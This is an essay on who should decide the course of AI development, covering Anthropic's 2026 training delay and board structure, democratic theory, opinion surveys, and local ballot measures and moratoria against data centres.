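Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) in November 2026, but Amodei announced that the company had postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. He explained that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the internal numbers that a thief could copy) and better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model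 that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

No law required any of this, and nobody outside the company had a vote on it. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, even though it would lose income by stopping.

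The people who could overrule Amodei are on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out who chooses them:

| Shares | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, and also the co-founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
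| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The co-founders' special voting share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote in board elections, so their candidate would win even if every public shareholder backed someone else. When most of the co-founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Special voting shares are common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure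 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The trust is more unusual. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the current four are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Employees can sometimes check the trustees' power. The trustees pick four directors, and for one designated seat, the board's nominating committee can reject their choice and send it to a staff vote.

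As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". A family living beside a data centre that runs Anthropic's models might well count as materially affected. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the family has to rely on the directors' goodwill or on other laws.

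Customers and employees can influence developers without having a vote. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". Governments can also intervene. Domino and Weedon recount in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that a US export control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend access to two new models it had already trained and released.

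### What "democratising AI" means

On a podcast from the science magazine Undark, the technology writer Greg Beato said companies should decide the future of AI, because they can do nothing without customers' consent. He finds it ironic that people called ChatGPT a threat to democracy just when millions could finally use such a tool themselves. The journalist Adam Becker replied that Beato was confusing market success with democracy.

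They were partly talking about different things. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means letting more people use AI, for instance through a free chatbot. Democratising development means letting more people help build or adapt it. Democratising profits means spreading the money more widely, perhaps through a tax or public fund. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI.

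Progress on one of these can set back another. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download widens both use and development, but it makes that decision on everyone's behalf, and nobody can recall the copies. Conversely, a public vote might restrict use. A government could also pay every resident a share of AI profits without giving any of them a say. Beato is right that ChatGPT democratised use, but Becker is also right that this did little for governance, which is what developers and the public are disputing.

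### Costs that fall on outsiders

Becker's case against leaving AI to companies starts with their profit motive. Their prices leave out the costs they impose on others, so customers' choices won't limit those costs. Someone acting for the people harmed has to limit them.

Beato answers that users already choose among many models and can refuse them all. A market also has an advantage over a vote because it reflects how much people care. Someone who depends on a chatbot for work will pay more for it than someone who is mildly curious, but their votes would count the same.

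But a market reflects only its customers' choices, and 51 per cent of American adults don't use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People can also use a product without approving of its effects. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, yet 48 per cent of them expect it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over. Like the job applicants in the earlier example, they may use chatbots partly to keep up with everyone else.

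Someone can accept Becker's premises and still want companies to make the decisions, provided they pay for the damage. Under a Pigouvian tax, the public would set the price of a tonne of carbon or an early death, and developers and customers would decide everything else. This works well for pollution, whose damage economists can at least estimate, but poorly for a small chance of catastrophe, because nobody could collect the money afterwards.

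Beato's argument from liberty is better than his argument from markets. He borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that a good society lets people try different ways of living. According to the Pew Research Center, only 4 per cent of American adults use chatbots for companionship. A majority that found this sad or creepy could easily outvote them, even if the practice harmed nobody else.

Mill thought society could restrict what people do to prevent harm to others. This argument therefore strongly supports an adult's choice to talk to a chatbot at home, but it gives very little support to an operator who wants to run gas turbines next to other people's homes, or to a developer who wants to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

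### Should everyone affected have a say?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a version for governments in 1970. Applied to AI, the argument is that developers' decisions affect other people's air, electricity bills and job prospects, so those people are entitled to take part in the decisions, whether or not they would gain overall. The principle would cover the 200 households in the earlier turbine example.

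The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad as it stands. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice matters enormously to all four, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Defenders can reply that she has a right to decide whom she marries, while a company has no comparable right to pollute the air its neighbours breathe. That reply is convincing, but it means that being affected is not enough to give someone a say. Someone first has to work out which decisions a person or company is entitled to make alone, and people disagree about that for AI.

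It is also hard to say who is affected. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), points out that the question is circular, because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who decides. He concludes that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. For carbon emissions that may be right in theory, but no institution could carry it out. The principle is more practical for a data centre's noise, which reaches a few streets.

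Giving everyone affected an equal vote can produce bad decisions too. Suppose a data centre would bring 1,000 users $100 of benefit each and cost 200 households $3,000 each. The users would win the vote by 1,000 to 200, although they would gain only $100,000 in total and the households would lose $600,000. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. If votes were weighted by these sums, the households would win six to one. But someone would first have to measure the stakes, and measuring them in dollars would turn the vote back into a cost–benefit analysis, with all its problems.

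A different objection is that voters don't know enough. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most people are too ill-informed to exercise power over others, and have little reason to learn more, since a single vote almost never changes a result. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), a January survey of 8,512 American adults, offers some support for this. A quarter had heard nothing about data centres, and for each effect the survey covered, roughly a fifth said they weren't sure.

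In the same survey, people who had heard more about data centres were more critical of their effects on energy costs and the environment, which gives little support to the idea that better-informed voters would side with developers. Among those who had heard a lot, 67 per cent thought data centres mostly bad for home energy costs and 63 per cent thought them mostly bad for the environment, compared with 42 and 48 per cent of those who had heard a little. Having heard a lot isn't the same as being well informed, and alarming news coverage might explain part of the gap. But more people thought data centres good than bad for local jobs, by 25 per cent to 15, and for local tax revenue, by 23 to 12.

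Brennan's objection also applies less to some questions than others. Few voters could judge whether a model's security is adequate, while an engineer at the developer probably could. But the engineer has no special knowledge of how much a neighbour minds the noise.

### Power that nobody outside can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By this reasoning, even a developer with a well-meaning chief executive has too much power if it can change or withdraw a language model that a billion people rely on and those people cannot hold it to account.

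The media scholar Dave Karpf makes a similar case against Amodei in particular. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He still objects to letting the industry regulate itself, because Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them when they get in its way.

One of those proposals was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, desks at the company and nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in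 the company's success.

Karpf wrote that in September. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators. That would address the complaint about enforcement but not the one about pay. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than those in a federal law, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. So even the head of a leading developer isn't arguing that developers alone should decide. His disagreement with Karpf is largely about who should write the rules.

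A developer's power over its users depends partly on how easily they can switch to a competitor. Beato points out that about ten large companies offer leading models, and the survey of chatbot users by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that people could switch fairly easily. Beato concedes that he would worry more if only three companies were left. Switching also doesn't help people who breathe turbine exhaust or workers whose employers have adopted a model.

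In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Democracies already have elected legislatures, and agencies and courts that apply the law. New forms of participation take a lot of time and money and may duplicate the work of these institutions. Himmelreich would rather improve the existing ones.

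This is a good argument against asking the public to vote on every model, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to developers, since legislatures and agencies are public bodies. Whether existing institutions are enough also depends on whom they answer to. Most people in the areas where the Southaven turbines raised pollution most live in Tennessee, so they can't vote out the Mississippi officials who approved the turbines.

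Public bodies can also end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler explained in 1971 why this is common. If a rule costs each of 100 million people $1 a year and brings one company $100 million, the company can profitably spend millions lobbying for it, while each person has little reason to fight it. AI developers have plenty of money to lobby with. But capture is a weak reason to prefer self-regulation, because the industry then controls its regulator from the start.

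### Choices that are hard to undo

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner compared introducing a technology to passing a law. He argued that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, and that changing course becomes very difficult once they have built the equipment, invested the money and formed habits around it. He concluded that early technical choices deserve the same public attention as legislation. If the public waits until language models are everywhere, developers may already have made the important decisions.

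Anthropic's filing discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). A company that owes that much needs customers for years, whatever anyone learns in the meantime about the effects of its products. It could rent out computers it no longer needed, but few companies would want them in a general slowdown.

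Beato thinks that rules should come later, once people know what the real problems are. Car manufacturers built engines and wheels before taillights, and regulators dealt with dangers as they appeared. That approach worked for taillights, which are cheap to add to a car. It worked much less well for motorways and suburbs, which cities can't easily remove now that people's lives depend on them, so the comparison supports Winner's view at least as much as Beato's.

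The most common argument for developers not waiting on the public is that their rivals won't wait. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman in May 2025 what would happen if the United States required government approval before companies released AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Amodei (2026) argues more carefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI may hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

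Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese developers kept working, a six-week delay would erase between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead, and a year's halt would erase all of it. The risk of losing the lead is a serious argument against a long halt in one country, but a much weaker one against rules that cause a delay of a few weeks, and it is no argument against requiring pollution controls on a turbine.

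Competition is also a reason to want public rules. Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend six months on safety. Each could take the other's customers by rushing if the other waits, and could lose its own by waiting if the other rushes. Both therefore rush and end up with a result that neither wanted. A law that binds both developers solves the problem within one country, but solving it between two countries requires an agreement between their governments.

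The objection that public decisions are too slow is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can set a standard in advance and let an agency apply it, rather than vote on each model. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote *Democratising AI* with Seger, also co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to guide technology. The project's 2023 white paper argues that better institutions could provide progress, safety and participation together, contrary to the common assumption that a society has to give up one to get the other two. This is more a hope than a finding, since nobody has tried such institutions on a decision as fast-moving as a training run.

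### Who chooses the weights?

In an earlier example, weighting dollars by income turned a data centre's gain of $4 million a year into a loss of $10 million. No measurement can settle which figure is right, because somebody has to decide how much each person's gains and losses matter.

In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that the public should control the objectives of AI systems, along with the data and computers needed to pursue them. He reasons that AI systems maximise some measurable objective, and because people want different things, whatever a system does will produce winners and losers. Judging whether the result is good for society therefore means weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Kasy proposes that the public exercise this control through debate and binding collective decisions at many levels of society.

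Kasy gives lending as an example. A bank's software predicts how likely each applicant is to repay and approves everyone above a threshold, which the bank sets at the point where lending stops being profitable. An applicant just below the threshold might have used the loan to start a business, but the software's objective doesn't include that loss. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the objective would still leave out the applicant's interests.

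The example fits a bank better than a chatbot. Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither objective determines where to build a data centre or who should breathe its exhaust. Kasy's reasoning about winners and losers also applies to those decisions, but dealing with them would require more than control over algorithms.

The last step also doesn't follow from the one before it. Weighing people's interests requires a value judgement, but a panel of philosophers or a company could make that judgement instead of voters. Kasy's conclusion needs the further premise that nobody's values have special authority over everyone else's. Most people in a democracy accept that premise, and it is compatible with delegating the details. In Britain, for example, Treasury officials set the income weights used in judging public spending, and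 an elected government can change them.

Domino and Weedon argue that the AI risks companies present as objective also reflect human choices about what to name and measure. The national sum for chatbots, for instance, left out noise from data centres.

Voting has its own trouble producing a consistent answer. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies on data centres:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
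|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No new rules | Pollution tax | Moratorium |
| Group B | Pollution tax | Moratorium | No new rules |
| Group C | Moratorium | No new rules | Pollution tax |

Group C dislikes the tax most because it thinks a tax would let companies pay to pollute. Two of the three groups prefer no new rules to a tax, two prefer a tax to a moratorium, and two prefer a moratorium to no new rules. Each policy would lose a vote against one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this kind and also meet a few mild conditions of fairness.

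This weakens the idea that a vote reveals the public's true weights. But it isn't an argument for letting developers decide, because they would have to combine the same conflicting preferences or ignore them. A legislature that chooses arbitrarily among the three policies at least does so publicly, and voters can replace it.

### What opinion surveys found

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a separate survey conducted with Bentley University.

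| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | "impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" | Negative 40%, equally positive and negative 31%, positive 16%, not sure 13% |
| Pew | Whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Pew | Confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | Not too much or none 67%, some 20%, more than that 5% |
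| Pew | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | Not too much or none 59%, some 25%, more than that 8% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm 39%, equal amounts 52%, more good 9% |

Americans are uneasy about AI, but most don't tell pollsters that it does more harm than good. They also distrust both the government and the developers to control it. Their views of the government seem to depend partly on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

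None of these questions was about who should decide, but a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That is strong support for public rules, including from many people who presumably doubt the government would enforce them well. The survey doesn't show which decisions respondents would leave to companies.

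A poll can inform a decision but can't replace one. The 63 per cent who think AI is advancing too quickly didn't have to say how much slower it should go or what they would give up in return. Some might accept a year's delay in new medical tools, and others might have meant only that they were tired of hearing about AI. To act on their answer, a legislature would have to choose a particular rule, fund it and face the people it harmed.

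Public opinion also changes quickly. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. A data centre takes up to two years to build and may run for decades, so a government that followed each year's poll could approve one and change its mind before it opened. Poll respondents also answer alone, usually in a few seconds, without having to listen to people who live next to the turbines or whose jobs depend on the model the turbines power.

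## Local votes, zoning and moratoria on data centres

Unlike a poll, a local vote can stop a data centre. American voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres between January and 13 November 2026, and chose to limit data centres in 46 of them, according to McCauley's (2026) article for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Most of these votes were about land use, because American local governments have wide powers over what people build and where. A town council has no say in whether a company trains or releases a model.

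### From application to referendum

Zoning divides a town into districts and lists what owners may do with the land in each. A developer whose site is in the wrong kind of district has to ask the council to rezone it. Planning officials review the request, the council holds hearings and votes, and the developer then needs approval for a detailed site plan. A council can also change the uses a district permits. An ordinance from Clarksville, Arkansas, adds data centres to the permitted uses in its industrial districts, a change that requires only a majority vote of the council.

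In many places, residents can force a public vote. In a referendum, voters decide whether to uphold or overturn something the council has passed, while an initiative lets residents propose a law themselves.

Amazon planned a $4 billion data centre in Wilmington, a small city in southwest Ohio, on 471 acres near homes and farmland. The project would create about 100 jobs, according to the radio station WYSU (2025). Ardent Technologies wanted about 500 acres for another data centre there. In December 2025, regional planners advised the city to wait before rezoning Ardent's land because they still had questions about Amazon's project and its effects on nearby property, the television station WCPO reported. The council approved the rezoning anyway the following February, by five votes to two, according to WHIO, another local station.

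Opponents then needed 1,122 valid signatures for a referendum, or 35 per cent of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529 signatures on 20 March (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). On 3 November, about 80 per cent of voters rejected the rezoning of all four parcels (The VW Independent, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, 2026).

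Wilmington's voters had no referendum on Amazon's site, apparently because the council rezoned the land as an emergency measure, which takes effect immediately. A resident sued on the grounds that this made a referendum harder, according to WCPO. In January, the city's planning commission postponed a vote on Amazon's site plan because the application lacked details about water demand and wildlife habitat (WYSU, 2026).

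Officials and judges often determine whether residents get a vote. The charter of Trenton, another Ohio city, lets 10 per cent of "electors" propose an amendment. According to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026), the city attorney said that could mean 128 signatures if electors are the people who voted in the last municipal election, or 820 if they are all registered voters. The council rejected a petition to ban data centres, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered a vote and Trenton's voters passed the measure in November. The court also ruled against the village of Ashville, which had argued that emergency legislation protected its deal with a data centre company from challenge, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

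Petitioners elsewhere were less successful. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Opponents in Mason, Michigan, wanted to overturn a data centre ordinance that they considered too weak, but the council repealed it before they could vote and was then free to write another.

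### What the measures do

Voters decided 41 of the 47 measures on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists them, and the table below groups them by what they do.

| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban, usually on large data centres | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
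| Rules for future projects, such as zoning, extra review or a public vote | 5 | Four passed, one failed |
| Approval of a particular site or deal | 6 | All failed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory question | 9 | Two opposing data centres passed; seven supporting them failed |

(Another website, Data Centers on the Ballot, counted 47 measures on that day alone, so the total depends on what counts as a measure about data centres.)

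In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) overstates the results of the local votes by writing that voters in all but one town had either banned data centres or halted all the planned ones. Nine of the measures were advisory questions with no legal force, and some of the others only set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or need over half a million gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. A data centre below all three thresholds could still go ahead without a vote.

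Partial bans can still keep out nearly everything AI developers want to build. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on a proposed state constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. Even the hypothetical 40-megawatt facility used earlier to calculate pollution damage would exceed that limit.

### Why 46 out of 47 is not a national verdict

Opponents organised most of these votes. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, of which 31 came from citizens' petitions and seven from local governments. A town whose residents welcome a data centre, or don't much mind one, has no petition and so no vote, which makes these results a poor guide to national opinion.

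The selection effect doesn't explain the size of the majorities, though. A small group can put a question on the ballot, but it needs wide support among voters to win by a large margin. In Upper Sandusky, an Ohio city of fewer than 7,000 people, 77 per cent voted in November 2026 to ban data centres within the city limits. In June, a company called Smartland Energy had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant there to power a data centre next door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped collect signatures against it, told the Ohio Capital Journal that people already knew about the issue and organisers only had to reach them in time. Smartland said it respected the outcome. Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier.

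Harwood, North Dakota, was the one exception among the 47. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large developments. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure would not have affected the data centre Applied Digital already had approval to build. The mayor objected to calling the vote a referendum on data centres, because the rules would also have covered other businesses and been expensive for a small city to follow.

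Clarksville, Arkansas, became the second exception on 1 December, when voters approved bonds for a data centre owned by the company Serverfarm, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The council had authorised up to $50 billion for equipment and $5 billion for land, and residents collected 425 signatures to force a vote on each. The two votes bring the year's total to 49 measures, of which 46 limited data centres.

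With these bonds, the city typically owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the lenders. The company makes agreed payments instead of ordinary property tax. The bond limit is more than eight times the project's stated cost, presumably to leave room for the servers that customers will install and replace over the years. The MH Observer reported that in July some residents hoped for good jobs and more money for schools and roads, while others wondered whether the city was giving away too much.

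Opponents in Harwood and Clarksville organised petitions but lost the votes. However, both towns were already getting a data centre, and neither vote was directly about whether to build it. Voters who would have refused a new data centre might reasonably have accepted the money from one that was coming anyway.

### Pausing instead of refusing

A moratorium stops new approvals for a limited time. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group critical of the industry, describes such pauses as time to write fuller protections or overhaul the rules. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most US states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* reports more than 300 bans and moratoria nationwide.

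A moratorium adopted to study data centres can end in a ban. In March 2026, the council of Urbana, Ohio, voted six to one for a 12-month moratorium to assess the effects of data centres, while a developer was preparing to build a $1 billion one (WYSU, 2026). Eight months later, Urbana's voters approved an outright ban, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

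Local restrictions can also be challenged over their timing or fail for lack of votes. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data centre is suing the Ohio village of Lordstown, claiming that the village changed its rules after the company had filed its plans, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. In Pulaski County, Arkansas, a year-long moratorium seemed to have passed until the clerk found a counting mistake. It had eight votes and needed ten out of 15 (Vrbin, 2026, *Data center moratorium in Arkansas' most populous county didn't pass, review finds*).

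#### New York and Maine

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. It applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year while officials study the projects' effects on the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The legislature had passed a broader moratorium in June, but Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work.

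Brown (2026) reports in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* that the order also starts a proceeding to make data centres "either pay more for their energy or supply their own". Charging them more would protect other customers' bills. Making them supply their own energy could too, but it might also lead companies to install gas turbines, which may do more damage than grid power.

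Maine nearly became the first state to pause data centre development when its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts, during which a council would study their effects on electricity prices, the grid and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. The legislature failed to override the veto, but the state ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council. Three Maine towns passed their own six-month moratoria in November.

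Mills objected to a statewide moratorium because it would also bind towns that want a data centre. In New York, Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, similarly argued that local governments should be free to make deals if the economic benefits were large enough, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). But a town that accepts a data centre for the tax revenue may also expose its neighbours to pollution and higher electricity bills. New York could pause development more easily than some states because the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere.

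#### Singapore's pause

Singapore replaced a moratorium on new data centres with conditions. The government stopped approving them in 2019, when existing data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity, and lifted the pause in January 2022. Companies then had to compete for limited capacity. Their data centres needed a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, which means cooling and other overheads can use at most 30 per cent as much electricity as computing. In 2023 the government chose four proposals with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

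Meanwhile, companies built data centres across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which had very few in 2021 and became one of the largest clusters in southeast Asia. Johor also had cheaper land and more of it, so some of this building would have happened without Singapore's pause. Singapore got more efficient buildings and kept control of its own electricity demand, but the pause probably reduced the region's total demand by much less than it reduced Singapore's.

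### Paying for consent

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on things like noise in return for local support. Such an agreement can turn the hypothetical compensation of the Kaldor–Hicks test into a real payment. In Wilmington, Amazon offered something similar, though as part of a tax deal. It would pay no ordinary property tax for 30 years and instead make agreed payments to the city, its schools and two other local bodies from 2035 to 2064.

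Suppose a data centre would bring $10 million of benefits a year, after the operator's costs, and do $3.5 million of harm to a town of 7,000 people, or $500 each. If the residents vote no, society loses $6.5 million a year. If the developer instead pays every resident $700, or $4.9 million in total, each resident is $200 better off and $5.1 million is left for the company and its customers. Coase described this kind of bargain, and the residents can insist on it because they have a veto.

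The money usually goes to the city or its schools, so the family closest to the cooling fans gets no more than a family across town. People downwind in another county get nothing. Residents also have to trust a promise of revenue that may run for decades. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 per cent of voters backed a rule requiring large data centres that receive tax incentives to provide a financial guarantee of the promised local revenue.

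The day after the November elections, an industry group called Infrastructure for America published a "good actor pledge". Its members promised to be open about their plans, invest in local communities and avoid straining power and water supplies. One member, Vantage, runs gas turbines beside homes in Loudoun County. A pledge is weaker than a community benefit agreement because residents generally can't sue a company for breaking a pledge.

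### What a local veto can decide

Local votes give people near a proposed site power over it, but they mostly determine where a data centre goes. An AI company can train a model in one state and run it in another, and Upper Sandusky's residents can use ChatGPT as much as they did before their ban. CommercialSearch reports that developers are increasingly looking at rural areas, but one of these, Hill County, in 2026 passed the first local moratorium in Texas. Companies rarely announce where they would otherwise have built, so it is hard to tell how many rejected projects move and how many are abandoned.

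If a project moves, the total harm can rise or fall, but voters in the first town have little reason to consider either possibility. The hypothetical 40-megawatt facility uses about 270,000 MWh a year, so moving it to a grid where each MWh does $10 more damage would add $2.7 million of damage a year. Moving it to a cleaner grid, or away from a large population, would reduce the damage.

The electorate is also too small in another way, because a data centre may serve millions of people who cannot vote on it unless they live in the town. Supporters of data centres add that blocking them means fewer jobs and helps China in the race to develop AI. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, from a firm that tracks legislation for businesses, objects that companies can negotiate over a bill but can do little to influence an initiative once it has qualified for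 the ballot. That is a fair criticism of a yes-or-no question, although residents can write conditions instead of a ban, as in the Grove City and Perry measures.

Defenders of local votes can reply that the developer already acts for distant users, because it earns money by serving them and can spend some of it on a better site, quieter equipment or a larger offer to the town. The neighbours have no comparable influence unless they can refuse. Mahoney connects the votes to a demand that Black environmental activists have made for generations, for both protection from pollution and a say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities. Huffman says she isn't against AI, and thinks there would have been less opposition if developers and residents had been on equal terms from the start.

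This reply is strongest for noise, traffic and the use of farmland, which affect the people who can vote. It is much weaker for air pollution. Fairfax County would have more than twice Loudoun's share of the exposure from the Vantage turbines, but Fairfax residents could not vote in Loudoun. Few local voters have a direct reason to consider the harm from carbon emissions either, since almost all of it falls elsewhere.

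As bans spread, local votes increasingly affect more than where data centres go. If one town refuses, a developer can try another, but hundreds of refusals can make suitable sites scarce, delay construction and raise the price of computing. AI companies would then have to train fewer or smaller models, or charge more for using them, although no town had voted for that. In Ohio, supporters of the 25-megawatt limit hope to hold a statewide vote on it in 2027. That vote would include many more of the people who use language models, as well as those who live downwind of data centres.

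## Regulators, legislatures and courts

A town can refuse a data centre, but it can't tax carbon emissions, decide who pays for a regional power line or inspect a language model before its release. Regulators, legislatures and courts can do these things. Each of their tools covers only some of the costs, and each gives the public a different way to take part.

| Tool | Costs it addresses | Who decides | How the public takes part |
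|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Energy and water use, indirectly | Legislators set the duty and regulators collect the figures | By using the figures, if anyone publishes them |
| Environmental impact assessment | Local pollution, noise and water use, sometimes carbon | A planning authority or government agency | Written comments, hearings and legal challenges |
| Electricity tariff for large users | Other customers' bills | A utility regulator | Hearings, often through a consumer advocate |
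| Pollution tax | Air pollution and climate damage | A legislature | Elections |
| Approval before release | Dangerous uses of a model | In the United States, the president's officials | Hardly at all so far |
| National moratorium | Potentially all of them | A legislature | Elections and campaigning |
| Lawsuit | Any harm that the law recognises | A judge | By suing |

### Disclosure, mostly to officials

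Muller had to assume how heavily American data centres run, and assuming heavier use added $9 billion to the estimated damage. A law requiring operators to report their electricity use would remove that uncertainty and give regulators the figures they need before they can tax or limit anything.

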